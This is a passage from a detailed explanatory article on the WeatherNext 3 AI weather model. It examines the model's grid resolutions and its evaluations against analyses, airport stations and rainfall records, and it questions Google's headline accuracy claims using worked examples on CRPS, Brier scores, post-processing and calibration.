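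Only upper-air wind is on the 25 km grid. Wind at heights of 10 m and 100 m, which matters to most users on the ground, is on the 10 km grid. Google's announcement also blurs this distinction by giving wind speed as an example of a 25 km quantity without specifying the height.

The 13 upper-air levels run from 1,000 hPa, close to sea level, to 50 hPa, about 20 km up. Most upper-air fields come every six hours, while all near-surface fields are hourly. The four long runs also include six-hour totals for sunlight and for the rain forecast trained on ECMWF's data. The network predicts these totals separately from the hourly amounts, so six hourly values may not add up exactly to the six-hour total.

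### "Five times sharper"

Google's description of WeatherNext 3 as "roughly five times sharper" than WeatherNext 2 applies only to temperature and dew point at 2 m. Google's specification for WeatherNext 2 doesn't list dew point, so temperature is the only quantity both models forecast that has a grid five times finer in WeatherNext 3. The grid for pressure, rain and wind near the ground is 2.5 times finer.

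Counting grid points instead of the distance between them gives larger factors, 25 for the 5 km fields and about six for the 10 km fields. These factors don't describe the whole model any better, because the upper-air grid still has as many points as before.

In its announcement, Google also contrasts the new hourly forecasts with the basic six-hour steps of WeatherNext 2. But customers who ran the older model on Google's cloud could already get hourly values from its second network. Google's specification for that model lists hourly temperature, wind, sea-level pressure and sea surface temperature, but rain only as six-hour totals. Hourly rain is therefore new, and for many users it is more useful than a finer map, because 12 mm in six hours could be steady light rain or a single violent downpour.

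AIFS ENS works in six-hour steps, and ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* says the model provides no output between them. Researchers have recently released a separate model that fills in the hours between steps, but Rasp and colleagues found that its forecasts were not yet readily available.

### Detail from terrain and detail from weather

The 5 km temperature map contains less weather information than its grid spacing suggests. The station output head interpolates an internal state on the 10 km grid, so the only new information at 5 km is each point's elevation and whether it is land or water.

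If three points lie in a row, 5 km apart, at heights of 600, 1,400 and 600 m, the middle one should be 5.2 °C colder than its neighbours at the typical rate of cooling with height. The 5 km map can show this cold ridge between two warmer valleys, which a 25 km grid would miss entirely.

Suppose rain from a small thunderstorm cools the air in one of the valleys by 6 °C, over an area 5 km wide. The two valley points have the same height and nearly the same internal state, so the head will give them nearly the same temperature, even though only one has cooled. For the same reason, it will give similar temperatures to a city centre and to woodland 5 km away at the same height, unless the 10 km state already reflects the difference.

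The 5 km temperatures in WeatherNext 3 don't affect the later forecast the way they would in a physics-based model with a 5 km grid. That kind of model would calculate wind, moisture and cloud for each cell, so cold air could drain into a valley overnight and form fog, which could delay the next morning's warming.

Google illustrates the finer grid with temperature maps of the UK and writes in the caption that the new model resolves "the intricate local topography". This is accurate, but resolving topography is different from resolving weather. Hills, valleys and coasts cause much of the local variation in temperature, so adding them is worthwhile, but a simple height correction to a coarser forecast would produce part of the same effect. Rasp and colleagues applied such a correction to the coarser temperature forecasts in their station tests, so any advantage the 5 km forecast keeps there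 must come from more than a fixed adjustment for height.

Grid spacing also overstates the detail a model can represent when it does simulate the weather. If bands of warm and cold air repeat every 20 km, a 10 km grid has only one point for each band, and the pattern disappears if those points fall on the boundaries between bands. A grid therefore cannot represent a repeating pattern shorter than two grid spacings. In practice, a physics-based model can move and develop a feature realistically only if the feature is several times larger than the grid spacing.

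Apart from two of the rain forecasts, WeatherNext 3 learned its 10 km surface fields by imitating HRES, which has cells about 9 km across. Even a perfect imitation would lack the small features that HRES cannot represent. The network's coarse internal mesh may limit the detail further. Each mesh point holds 1,024 numbers, which can describe much finer patterns than one value could, but it isn't obvious how fine.

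A power spectrum, which gives the amount of variation in a field at each length scale, can help estimate a forecast's real resolution. If a forecast has realistic variation at 100 km but far too little at 30 km, its real resolution lies somewhere between. Rühling Cachay and colleagues calculated power spectra for their own model and found faults near the poles that the average scores had not revealed. Rasp and colleagues publish no power spectrum for WeatherNext 3. They score rainfall averaged over areas of different sizes, but this tests accuracy over larger areas and doesn't determine the size of the smallest realistic features.

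### How the grids compare with physics-based models

Rasp and colleagues say WeatherNext 3 matches the resolution of ENS for surface quantities, which is true of its grid spacing. ENS has had cells of about 9 km since June 2023, when ECMWF halved the spacing from 18 km. In the upper air, ENS still has 9 km cells, while WeatherNext 3 has a 25 km grid. This difference matters most where the ground shapes the wind above it, such as over and around a mountain range.

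ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model "indispensable" for high-resolution fields and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. It compares that model with ECMWF's own AI models, which have a 31 km grid. WeatherNext 3 weakens the argument about high-resolution fields for weather near the ground, although it learned its 10 km surface fields from the physics-based model.

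Physics-based models are also getting finer. As part of Destination Earth, an EU programme, ECMWF runs an experimental global version of its model with 4.4 km cells. ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee noted, in an assessment included in Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, that this version still scores higher than the operational one. Finer grids therefore still improve physics-based forecasts, but they require much more computation. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of air columns to calculate, and the model usually has to take time steps half as long to remain stable, so the work grows about eightfold. WeatherNext 3 takes six-hour steps on any grid, so extra surface detail adds comparatively little computation.

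Many national weather services also run regional models with cells of a few kilometres. At that spacing, a model can simulate the rising and sinking air in a large thunderstorm from the equations of motion, instead of estimating the storm's average effect with a parameterisation. The simulated storm can then spread cold air along the ground and set off new storms nearby. Regional models need a global forecast to supply the weather at their edges.

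WeatherNext 3 has learned from satellite-based rain maps how rain tends to fall in a given weather situation, rather than simulating storms in this way. This may well give a good estimate of the chance of a downpour. But the model can't provide what a regional model computes inside the storm, and its outputs don't include gusts, hail or lightning. A 10 km rain forecast and a 3 km storm simulation provide different information, so the grid spacing alone doesn't show which is more useful.

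Google says the 5 km grid is especially valuable in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, where the cost of regional models has left many places without detailed forecasts. This is a reasonable hope for temperature and humidity, but the forecasts need more caution where stations are sparse. The map is as detailed in Bolivia as in Germany, for example, but is based on far fewer measurements there. For storms, which cause much of the dangerous weather in the tropics, these regions get a 10 km rain forecast but still lack a model that simulates the storms themselves.

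## Checking temperature, wind and humidity over a test year

Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 on all of 2024, using a version trained on data up to the end of 2023 so that the test weather was not in its training data. They compared it mainly with a version of WeatherNext 2 trained to the same date, and used ENS as the main comparison for quantities that WeatherNext 2 doesn't predict. The scores cover forecasts with nominal starts at 00 and 12 UTC, two of the 24 daily runs, so they exclude all the runs that begin from a short HRES forecast instead of an analysis.

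| Forecast | Compared with | Checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-air wind, temperature and humidity at 0.25° | WeatherNext 2, ENS | HRES starting fields |
| Surface temperature, wind and pressure at 0.1° | WeatherNext 2, ENS (except pressure) | HRES starting fields |
| Dew point, cloud and sunlight at 0.1° | ENS | HRES data |
| Temperature at 2 m and wind at 10 m | WeatherNext 2, ENS | Held-out airport stations |
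| Relative humidity at 2 m | ENS | Held-out airport stations |

### Why the choice of truth matters

A model that learned from analyses can score well against them by copying their mistakes. Suppose the analysis gives 14 °C for a valley where a thermometer reads 11 °C. A forecast of 14 °C would have no error when checked against the analysis, while a forecast of 11 °C would be 3 °C off, even though it matches the thermometer.

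Such differences are common. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ERA5 with more than 10,000 weather stations in 2025. The typical difference (the root mean square) was 2.1 °C for temperature, 2.5 °C for dew point and 2.0 m/s for wind speed, and temperature and dew point differed more in complex terrain. Not all of this is error in ERA5, because a thermometer measures one spot and a grid value represents a much larger area. Still, a model can predict ERA5 very well and be wrong for a given town. In *RealBench*, good scores against ERA5 did not guarantee good scores at stations.

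The data used as truth can change which model ranks first. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) compared several weather centres' forecasts of tropical wind about 1.5 km up. When each centre was scored against its own analysis, ECMWF did not rank first at short lead times. Against observations, it had the smallest overall error. Smoother analyses are easier to match, but this advantage shrinks when forecasts are checked against real measurements.

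An hourly test by Rasp and colleagues also shows how much the choice of reference data affects the measured error. For the first five hours of each forecast, the only hourly reference available was the HRES forecast that started from the same analysis. At six hours, the reference switched to a new analysis, which included new observations, and the measured error jumped. It had been lower until then partly because the forecast and the reference started with the same errors.

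This problem should have little effect on the comparison with WeatherNext 2, because both models learned from HRES fields and start from them. But scores against the analysis probably favour Google's models somewhat over ENS. Training pushes Google's models to match the next HRES field at every step, including any systematic error in it, while ENS runs its equations without that adjustment.

ECMWF also has more than one analysis that can be used to check surface temperature forecasts. It usually checks its own forecasts against a version with an extra processing step, which mainly changes temperature near the ground. Rasp and colleagues instead used the fields that HRES starts from. They note that checking against weather stations avoids the need to choose between analyses.

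### Results against the analyses

In the upper air, WeatherNext 3 had a lower CRPS than WeatherNext 2 for most combinations of variable, height and lead time. The improvement was roughly 5% at medium range. Humidity forecasts at middle and upper levels improved most, which may be due to the satellite images. The upper-air grid is no finer than before, so none of the gain comes from higher resolution.

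Rasp and colleagues equate the 5% with about six hours of lead time. Forecast error grows with lead time, so a percentage can be converted into hours by finding the lead time at which the older model had the same error. For example, a five-day WeatherNext 3 forecast would be about as accurate as a WeatherNext 2 forecast for four days and 18 hours ahead.

They compare this six-hour gain with the traditional rate of progress in weather forecasting, about one day of lead time per decade. At that rate, six hours would take two and a half years, whereas WeatherNext 3 came a little over a year after the paper on WeatherNext 2. But the improvement is smaller than the previous one, from GenCast to WeatherNext 2, which Google puts at around 10–20%.

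WeatherNext 3 also beat WeatherNext 2 on every surface variable that both models predict, with the largest gain in temperature at 2 m. The finer grid did contribute here. The reference was on a 0.1° grid, so Rasp and colleagues had to interpolate the 0.25° forecasts from WeatherNext 2. If a 0.1° point lies in a narrow valley, the interpolated temperature may come partly from the surrounding ridges.

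To separate the effect of interpolation from that of better forecasting, they repeated the test using only the points that both grids share. WeatherNext 2's grid has points every 0.25° and the finer grid has them every 0.1°, so the two coincide every 0.5°. This leaves only one in 25 points of the finer grid, but WeatherNext 2 needs no interpolation at those points.

WeatherNext 3's scores hardly changed, which suggests that the common points are no easier or harder than the rest. WeatherNext 2 did better than before, especially for temperature and sea-level pressure at short lead times, but WeatherNext 3 still beat it, though by a smaller margin. Its surface forecasts are therefore better even without the finer grid. The earlier, larger margin is still relevant to users, who would have to interpolate the WeatherNext 2 forecast to get a value between its grid points.

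WeatherNext 3 beat ENS by more than it beat WeatherNext 2. It also had a substantially lower CRPS than ENS for dew point, cloud and sunlight, which WeatherNext 2 doesn't predict. An analysis describes one moment and contains no hourly or six-hourly total of sunlight, so the reference for sunlight has to come from a short HRES forecast. The sunlight test therefore shows only that WeatherNext 3 is better than ENS at predicting what HRES will later calculate. Rasp and colleagues report no checks of the cloud or sunlight forecasts against instruments on the ground, which solar farm operators would want to see. They also report no checks of the upper-air forecasts against weather balloons.

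WeatherNext 3 did worse than the comparison model for some variables at a lead time of six hours, and occasionally at 12. Rasp and colleagues don't know why and say finding out would take further experiments. They add that the six-hour result has little practical effect, because such a forecast is out of date before it reaches users. This is a good answer for six hours, but a 12-hour forecast still has about five hours left when it arrives, which matters to someone deciding whether to pour concrete or de-ice a road.

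### Results at weather stations

WeatherNext 3 improved most in the test against thermometers. At short lead times, its CRPS for temperature at 2 m was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. The improvement over ENS in relative humidity was similar. These figures are for the 5 km forecasts from the station output head, at airport stations Google had kept out of training.

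If both maximum gains occurred at about the same lead time, WeatherNext 2 was about 14% better than ENS for temperature, even though its grid is 2.5 times coarser. A fine grid alone evidently doesn't ensure a good local forecast.

A station is rarely at the same height as the surrounding grid points, so Rasp and colleagues corrected the temperature forecasts on the 0.1° and 0.25° grids for the difference. They followed ECMWF, whose standard rule, as Haiden and colleagues describe it, is

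$$T_{\text{station}} = T_{\text{grid}} - 0.0065\,(z_{\text{station}}-z_{\text{grid}}).$$

Here $T$ is temperature in °C and $z$ is height in metres. If the model gives 10 °C at a height of 900 m and the station is at 500 m, the corrected forecast is 10 + 0.0065 × 400 = 12.6 °C. The correction helped the coarser forecasts most. It made almost no difference to the 5 km forecasts, so their published scores don't include it.

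This correction makes the comparison fairer, but it is rough. On nights when valleys are colder than the slopes, the fixed rule moves the forecast in the wrong direction, whereas the station output head can adapt. Rasp and colleagues also describe the correction only for temperature. If they left dew point and humidity uncorrected, some of WeatherNext 3's humidity gain over ENS may come from having the right height.

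For wind at 10 m, the CRPS was 5% lower at short lead times. The wind forecast doesn't come from the station output head, so training on station readings can't explain the improvement. Wind readings are noisy because a passing gust or a nearby hangar can change them. This noise adds to every model's error, which makes a real improvement look small as a percentage.

The model's other temperature forecast, which is on a 0.1° grid and was trained on ECMWF's data, also did well. Rasp and colleagues take this as evidence that higher resolution helps. But the station output head did substantially better, so much of the 30–40% gain comes from training on station readings.

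The 0.1° forecast's error at stations was large in the first hours and then fell sharply, although forecasts normally get worse with time. Rasp and colleagues think this happens because the analysis doesn't match the station readings. All 64 members start from the same analysis, so at first they are nearly identical and all wrong by about the same amount. As they spread out, more of them come close to the reading, and CRPS improves.

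Rasp and colleagues compared the station output head's scores at training stations and held-out stations to see whether it had memorised particular sites. WeatherNext 2 and ENS never trained on either group, yet both had slightly larger errors at the training stations, so those stations must by chance be slightly harder to forecast. WeatherNext 3 had almost the same temperature error in both groups and a slightly smaller humidity error at the training stations. Since those stations are harder to forecast, it must have benefited from training on them. This advantage is only a few percent, far too small to explain its lead over the other models.

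### Was ENS at its best?

ENS had two disadvantages in this test. The smaller one was that some of its surface forecasts came from an archive that stores them at reduced resolution. Rasp and colleagues estimate that this raised the CRPS of ENS by about 0.02 °C for temperature in the analysis test and 0.02 m/s for wind at stations, much less than the gap between ENS and WeatherNext 3.

The other handicap is that ECMWF made a major upgrade to its model on 12 November 2024, so the forecasts for about 86% of the test year came from the older version. The new one uses temperature readings from weather stations by day and night, which the old one did not. According to Haiden and colleagues, the upgrade reduced the CRPS of ENS for temperature at 2 m by 11% one day ahead in northern winters, and by 2% ten days ahead. For wind at 10 m, the reductions were 12% and 6%.

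An 11% reduction in the error of ENS would shrink a 40% lead to about 33% if WeatherNext 3 stayed the same. But the model might improve too, since it starts from the same upgraded analyses. The upgrade could matter more for wind, because 12% is more than twice the 5% improvement that Rasp and colleagues report. They also ran a live test in 2026, after the upgrade.

### What a corrected forecast would score

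Rasp and colleagues compared the station output head with forecasts that were raw except for the height correction. Few weather services would give users an ENS temperature for a particular town without first correcting it from station records, a step known as statistical post-processing.

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, describe a common method called ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS. It replaces the ensemble with a smooth probability curve. For temperature, the curve is usually a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

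$$\mu = a+b\bar f,\qquad \sigma^2=c+dS^2.$$

$\bar f$ is the mean of the ensemble members and $S$ is their standard deviation. A program finds the values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that give the lowest CRPS over past forecasts and readings, often from the station being forecast.

Suppose ENS has usually been 2 °C too warm at a valley airport, and its members have been too close together. The program might find $a=-2$, $b=1$, $c=2.25$ and $d=1$. If the next ensemble has a mean of 8 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, the correction lowers the mean to 6 °C and raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt{2.25+1}$, or about 1.8 °C.

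Such corrections help a great deal. *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) tested several more elaborate methods on ECMWF temperature forecasts at German stations. They lowered the CRPS from 1.03 for the raw ensemble to between 0.72 and 0.76, a reduction of 26–30%. The observed temperature fell within the raw ensemble's range only 63% of the time, while a reliable 50-member ensemble should contain it about 96% of the time. The corrected forecasts came close to 96%.

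If post-processing improved ENS as much in Google's test as it did in the German test, a 40% lead for WeatherNext 3 would fall to between 14 and 19%. This is only a rough estimate, because the German test used different stations, dates and lead times. It suggests that post-processing could remove more than half of the lead, but that WeatherNext 3 might still be ahead.

Other studies make it unlikely that Germany is a special case. In *D-Vine GAM Copula based Quantile Regression with Application to Ensemble Postprocessing* (2023), every correction method tested on 2 m temperature significantly beat the raw ensemble at more than 90% of stations. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) used stations around the world and forecasts from 2004 to 2014. EMOS substantially reduced the CRPS at the vast majority of these stations, but by less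 at longer lead times.

The station output head also improves forecasts most at short lead times, probably for the same reason. The large-scale weather a day ahead is fairly certain, so much of the error comes from local effects that the head can learn to correct. Ten days ahead, most of the error comes from not knowing which air mass will be over the station, and station records can't help much with predicting that.

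Post-processing can also change how two models compare. Kocsis and Baran compared wind forecasts from ENS and AIFS ENS at 9,246 stations between July and November 2025. The raw ENS forecasts were substantially better at all lead times. After post-processing, the difference was much smaller and was mostly significant only at short lead times. Part of ENS's advantage had come from a smaller local bias, and local bias is relatively easy to correct.

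WeatherNext 2 could also benefit from correction. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology applied its existing correction system to ECMWF's single AI forecast without changing the settings. According to *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (2025), the AI forecast improved about as much as the physics-based ones. A full test would therefore include corrected versions of both ENS and WeatherNext 2.

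It would also have to treat the held-out stations fairly. EMOS usually works best when it learns from a station's own record, but the station output head had no record from these stations. The ENS correction would therefore have to be learned from the training stations only and then extended to the held-out ones. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to correct the forecasts at stations with records and then interpolate. It compares this method with neural networks that do both at once, and reports no known earlier systematic comparison of the two approaches. So Google had no established benchmark to use, although it had the station data to build one.

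Rasp and colleagues acknowledge the long history of post-processing but argue for doing both the forecast and the correction in one model. This saves processing time by removing the separate correction stage, and it lets the station output head draw on the network's internal state. The model can also make forecasts for places without a station, which conventional post-processing can do only with an additional model.

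These advantages matter most to someone who needs a forecast for a farm or road with no weather record. A user with years of readings from one site can instead fit a local correction to that site's thermometer. Many services refit their corrections every day on recent forecasts, while the station output head changes only when Google retrains it. Users can also combine the two approaches. Google's *Benefits and limitations* says that users who need close agreement with surface measurements may still have to correct the forecasts for bias, and that training on station readings only partly solves the problem.

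### What the test stations can't show

The published station scores use only the airport network. Google held out 5% of about 5,000 airports, so the scores cover roughly 250 of them. Airports are more evenly spread around the world than stations in the regional networks, but they are usually on flat, open ground. The test therefore provides little evidence of accuracy on steep slopes, in forests or in city centres, where a 5 km map might seem most useful.

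Most held-out stations are also in regions with many training stations, so they provide little evidence of the model's accuracy in much of Africa or the high Andes. These places count for little in a global average over stations, and Rasp and colleagues publish no separate scores for them.

The early biases over the Andes and Himalayas suggest that the average score can miss large regional errors. The artificial stations greatly reduced these biases, but Rasp and colleagues report no improvement in the scores at held-out stations. The test probably has very few stations in the areas where the errors were largest.

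Google could better test its hopes for Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region by excluding every station in one region, such as East Africa or the central Andes, retraining only the station output head, and scoring it on the stations left out.

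## Checking the rain forecasts

No rainfall record is reliable everywhere, so Rasp and colleagues tested the 2024 rain forecasts against three records. In its announcement, Google reports a CRPS up to 60% lower than that of older models when measured against IMERG, 30% lower against MRMS (a rainfall record from US ground radar), and 10% lower against rain gauges. Google also promises users of its products rain forecasts that are "up to 50% more accurate".

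### What each percentage compares

| Claim | Score | Truth | Rain total | Compared with | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% better | CRPS | IMERG | 6 hours | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | Early |
| Up to 30% better | CRPS | MRMS | 6 hours | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | Early |
| Up to 10% better | CRPS | Rain gauges | 24 hours | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | Early |
| Up to 50% better (developer pages) | Brier score and CRPS | IMERG | Not given | Physics-based models | Not given |
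| Up to 50% better (Google's products) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | A day or more |

The first three figures come from the paper, where Rasp and colleagues present them as results of the rain output trained on PARDIG, Google's own rainfall estimate. They give one maximum for both comparison models, so it isn't clear whether the 60% lead is over WeatherNext 2 or ENS.

All three are maxima at early lead times, so the average gain over 15 days must be smaller. If a maximum is for the first six-hour total, the rain has already fallen by the time users get the forecast. ENS is also particularly weak in those hours. Rasp and colleagues found that its members differed far too little at six hours. They think the likely cause is spin-up, the time a physics-based model needs to develop clouds and rain that fit its starting winds and humidity.

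The 50% figure that Google promises for its products is harder to trace because Google doesn't say which score it used, what data it treated as the truth, or which earlier forecasts it compared with. The promise applies to people planning a day or more ahead, perhaps because Google has a separate model, MetNet, for rain in the next 12 hours. 9to5Google repeated the figure in Google's words.

No published test matches this claim exactly. The closest is on Google's benchmarks page, which reports a Brier score and CRPS up to 50% lower than those of physics-based models, measured against IMERG. (The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain.) Google's overview repeats the figure and attributes it to training on three sources of rain data. Neither page gives a lead time or explains why the maximum is 50% when the paper reports 60%.

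Google adds that the forecasts will improve most where they have been least reliable. That is plausible, but Rasp and colleagues publish separate rain scores only for the US.

Even a real 50% improvement may only slightly increase how often a forecast is right. If one yes-or-no rain forecast is wrong on 10 days in 100 and a better one is wrong on five, the error has halved, but the share of correct forecasts has risen only from 90% to 95%.

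### Why the gain shrinks from 60% to 10%

IMERG covers the oceans and the tropics, which the other two records mostly miss, but WeatherNext 3 was trained on it, which gives it an advantage over WeatherNext 2 and ENS. The version tested was not trained on the IMERG maps for 2024, but it had learned from earlier years how much rain such maps usually show, and where. The PARDIG output was trained on different data, but it shares a network with the IMERG output, and Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that this could help it too.

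Light rain is much more common in ECMWF's data than in IMERG, so a model that predicted ECMWF's rain perfectly would still have large errors when judged against IMERG.

Ground radar, where available, supports IMERG on this point, but it is less clear which dataset is right closer to the poles. Shalev and colleagues found that beyond about 50° latitude, ECMWF's data shows the most rain and snow, IMERG shows less and PARDIG shows the least. A model that correctly predicts light snow there may get a worse score because IMERG missed it.

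MRMS is a more independent test, because Google didn't use ground radar as a training target. MRMS combines about 180 radars with gauge readings. The amount of rain has to be inferred from the strength of the radar echoes, but experts regard MRMS as more accurate than IMERG. Rasp and colleagues left out places with poor radar data.

IMERG's role in training may not explain the whole drop from 60% to 30%. MRMS covers only the contiguous US, less than 2% of the Earth's surface, and older models may simply forecast rain better there than over tropical oceans, which would leave less to improve. Rasp and colleagues don't report how the forecasts score against IMERG over the US alone. The closer that gain is to 60%, the more of the drop is due to the switch from IMERG to MRMS rather than to the region.

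Rain gauges measure rain directly, but each one samples a spot much smaller than a grid cell. If a shower drops 4 mm on half of a 10 km cell and misses the other half, the cell's average is 2 mm, while a gauge inside it will read either 4 mm or nothing. A perfect forecast of the average would differ from the gauge reading by 2 mm in either case.

This unavoidable error makes improvements look smaller in percentage terms. Suppose a model's typical error at gauges is 1.0 mm, of which 0.8 mm would remain even with a perfect forecast for every cell. Halving the avoidable 0.2 mm reduces the total error to 0.9 mm, an improvement of only 10%.

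The longer accumulation period probably has a similar effect. If a band of rain arrives three hours later than forecast, two consecutive six-hour totals can be badly wrong while the total for the day is right. Better timing therefore counts for less in the gauge test, which uses 24-hour totals. Any advantage in the first six hours, when ENS is still spinning up, also has less effect on the result.

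Gauges are also unevenly spread. Shalev and colleagues tested PARDIG with gauges from the same data service, and only 2,841 of them (about 8%) were between 30°S and 30°N, an area that covers half of the Earth's surface. They also cite an estimate that only 13.4% of the world's land has enough gauges to meet the World Meteorological Organization's requirements for measuring annual rainfall. A global average over gauges therefore mainly reflects wealthier countries outside the tropics.

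The 10% figure is the most relevant one for someone who wants to know how much rain will fall on a particular garden in Europe or North America. It provides little evidence about forecasts for central Africa, where Google expects larger improvements but has few rain gauges to check them.

### The PARDIG and IMERG outputs compared

WeatherNext 3 gives separate rain forecasts learned from PARDIG, IMERG and ECMWF's data. The table shows whether the PARDIG or the IMERG forecast did better against each ground-truth dataset.

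| Truth | CRPS | Brier score, 6-hour totals |
|---|---|---|
| IMERG | IMERG output (6-hour totals) | IMERG output |
| MRMS | PARDIG output (6-hour totals) | PARDIG output |
| Rain gauges | About equal (24-hour totals) | PARDIG output |

The IMERG output scores better than the PARDIG output only when both are checked against IMERG. At rain gauges, the two do equally well on daily totals, perhaps because NASA's monthly gauge correction improves IMERG's amounts more than its timing. Over six hours, when timing matters more, the PARDIG output does better at gauges too. In a live test in summer 2026, the PARDIG output also did better against US radar, and the two were about equal at gauges.

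Shalev and colleagues report that on US radar, for six-hour totals at a lead time of six hours, the PARDIG output had a CRPS about 15% lower than the IMERG output and 30% lower than the output trained on ECMWF's rain.

All three outputs come from the same network and the same forecast of winds, moisture and storms, so the differences between them must come from the rain data used to train each one. The 30% equals the maximum gain over older models on US radar. If the two figures refer to similar lead times, then without the new rain data, the larger network and satellite images would have improved WeatherNext 3's results on this test only slightly.

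Google gave the PARDIG output 15 times as much weight in training as the hourly rain from ECMWF, so some of its advantage in that comparison may come from the extra weight rather than from better data. Training another version with equal weights would show how much of the advantage remains.

The scores for six-hour and daily totals also test whether rain varies together realistically from hour to hour, which training doesn't directly reward. The PARDIG and IMERG outputs are hourly, so a program has to add up the hours within each ensemble member. The spread of a six-hour total would be about 2.4 times the spread of one hour (the square root of six) if the hours varied independently, and six times if they rose and fell together. Real rain is somewhere in between, and a model that got this wrong would have the wrong spread in its totals even if it forecast each hour well.

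### Most of the gain is in light rain

CRPS judges the whole range of predicted amounts. To find out which amounts improved, Rasp and colleagues used the Brier score, which judges the predicted chance of one event, such as at least 1 mm of rain in six hours. For $N$ forecasts it is

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2 .$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted chance, from 0 to 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$ if it rains and $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$ if it stays dry.

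Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on seven of them. The average score is $(7\times0.09+3\times0.49)/10=0.21$. Forecasting 100% every day would have scored 0.30, and 50% would have scored 0.25. The best (lowest) score comes from giving the chance that matches how often it rains.

Each squared gap that CRPS adds up is a Brier score for one possible amount of rain, so a model can improve its CRPS a great deal by getting small amounts right, without forecasting heavy rain any better.

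If a place stays dry for six hours, an ensemble in which 60% of the members predicted 0.5 mm of drizzle there and the rest predicted none has a CRPS of $0.6^2\times0.5=0.18$ mm. If only 20% of the members predicted the drizzle, the CRPS is $0.2^2\times0.5=0.02$ mm. This is an 89% improvement, although both ensembles give the same zero chance of a downpour.

Something like this probably explains much of the 60%. Rasp and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.2, 1 and 4 mm of rain in six hours. The PARDIG and IMERG outputs both beat WeatherNext 2 and ENS at all three thresholds, at every lead time and against every reference dataset. But the gains were largest for the lightest rain, close to the line between rain and no rain.

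The older models are weakest there. ENS is the kind of physics-based model that produces too much drizzle, and WeatherNext 2's only training data for rain came from ECMWF. In both ERA5 and HRES, more than four-fifths of the area with rain gets less than 1 mm an hour. Correcting the excess drizzle helps people decide whether to hang out washing or spray a crop, but it doesn't mean a model can predict floods.

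The tests stop at 4 mm in six hours, which is less than 0.7 mm an hour if it falls steadily. Many places get that much on an ordinary wet afternoon. CRPS includes heavier rain but averages it with all the other cases, so none of the headline percentages shows how well the model forecasts heavy rain. PARDIG's good scores for much heavier rain don't show this either, because they measure how well it estimates rain that has already fallen.

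Rasp and colleagues leave extreme rain to future work because there are too few cases to score reliably. The Brier score is also hard to interpret for rare events. If an event happens in 1% of six-hour periods, a forecaster who always gives it no chance scores 0.01, close to a perfect 0, without ever warning anyone. Always forecasting a 1% chance gives almost the same score, 0.0099. Useful warnings would improve the score by more than that difference, but the scores are all so small that a few storms can change the ranking.

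### Whether a 70% chance means 70%

Rain forecasts are well calibrated if it rains about 70% of the time when the predicted chance is 70%, and likewise for other probabilities. Rasp and colleagues checked this with a reliability diagram. They grouped the forecasts by predicted chance of rain and plotted that chance against how often it rained in each group. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal.

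The calibration check compared the forecast chance of at least 1 mm of rain in six hours with IMERG data, which served as the truth. On a reliability diagram, the PARDIG output was closer than WeatherNext 2 and ENS to the diagonal, where forecast chances match how often it rained. It stayed well calibrated through all 15 days. The two older models were overconfident, since it rained less often than predicted when they gave a high chance of rain.

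Overconfidence worsens a model's Brier score by a definite amount. Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain on a set of occasions, but it rains on only 55% of them. The model's average score on those occasions is $0.55\times0.09+0.45\times0.49=0.27$. Forecasts of 55% would have lowered the score to 0.2475. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap between the predicted chance and the actual frequency.

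Rasp and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to ensemble members that are too alike. Too much drizzle could also contribute. A member that predicts 0.2 mm every hour reaches 1.2 mm in six hours, enough to count as rain in this test. If many members do this where IMERG shows less than 1 mm, the predicted chance of rain will be too high even if the members differ by the right amount.

Weather services can correct both faults. If past forecasts of 70% came true 55% of the time, a service can publish 55% the next time the model forecasts 70%. Rasp and colleagues compare the new model with uncorrected rain forecasts from ENS and WeatherNext 2, as they did for temperature, so a user who already makes such corrections will probably see a smaller gain than they report.

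The result may not carry over to individual locations either. WeatherNext 3 trained on IMERG, and the diagrams use no radar or gauge data. IMERG also gives an average over a 10 km cell. On a day of scattered showers, the chance of 1 mm in one garden can differ a lot from the chance that the cell averages 1 mm. Repeating the test with rain gauges would show whether the percentages are reliable where people live.

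A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains in 10% of six-hour periods, a forecast of 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone pick the drier of two days. The Brier score and CRPS depend on both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish wet periods from dry ones, and WeatherNext 3 did better on these scores too.

### Rain over whole regions

River floods depend on how much rain falls over a whole catchment, the area that drains into the river. A model can give the right chance of rain at every point and still get the catchment's total badly wrong.

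Suppose a catchment has ten equal parts, each with a 50% chance of 10 mm of rain and otherwise none, and the river floods if average rainfall reaches 8 mm. If one large storm will either hit or miss all ten parts, the chance of a flood is 50%. If rain falls independently in each part, at least eight of the ten must get rain, and the chance is about 5%. Scoring each point separately doesn't distinguish these two forecasts, because both give every part the same 50% chance of rain.

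Rasp and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts over areas of different sizes. For a patch around every grid point, they calculated either the average or the maximum rainfall in each ensemble member and in IMERG, then used these values to compute CRPS. The patches cover roughly equal areas at all latitudes, and the final average gives less weight to points near the poles, where the grid points are closer together.

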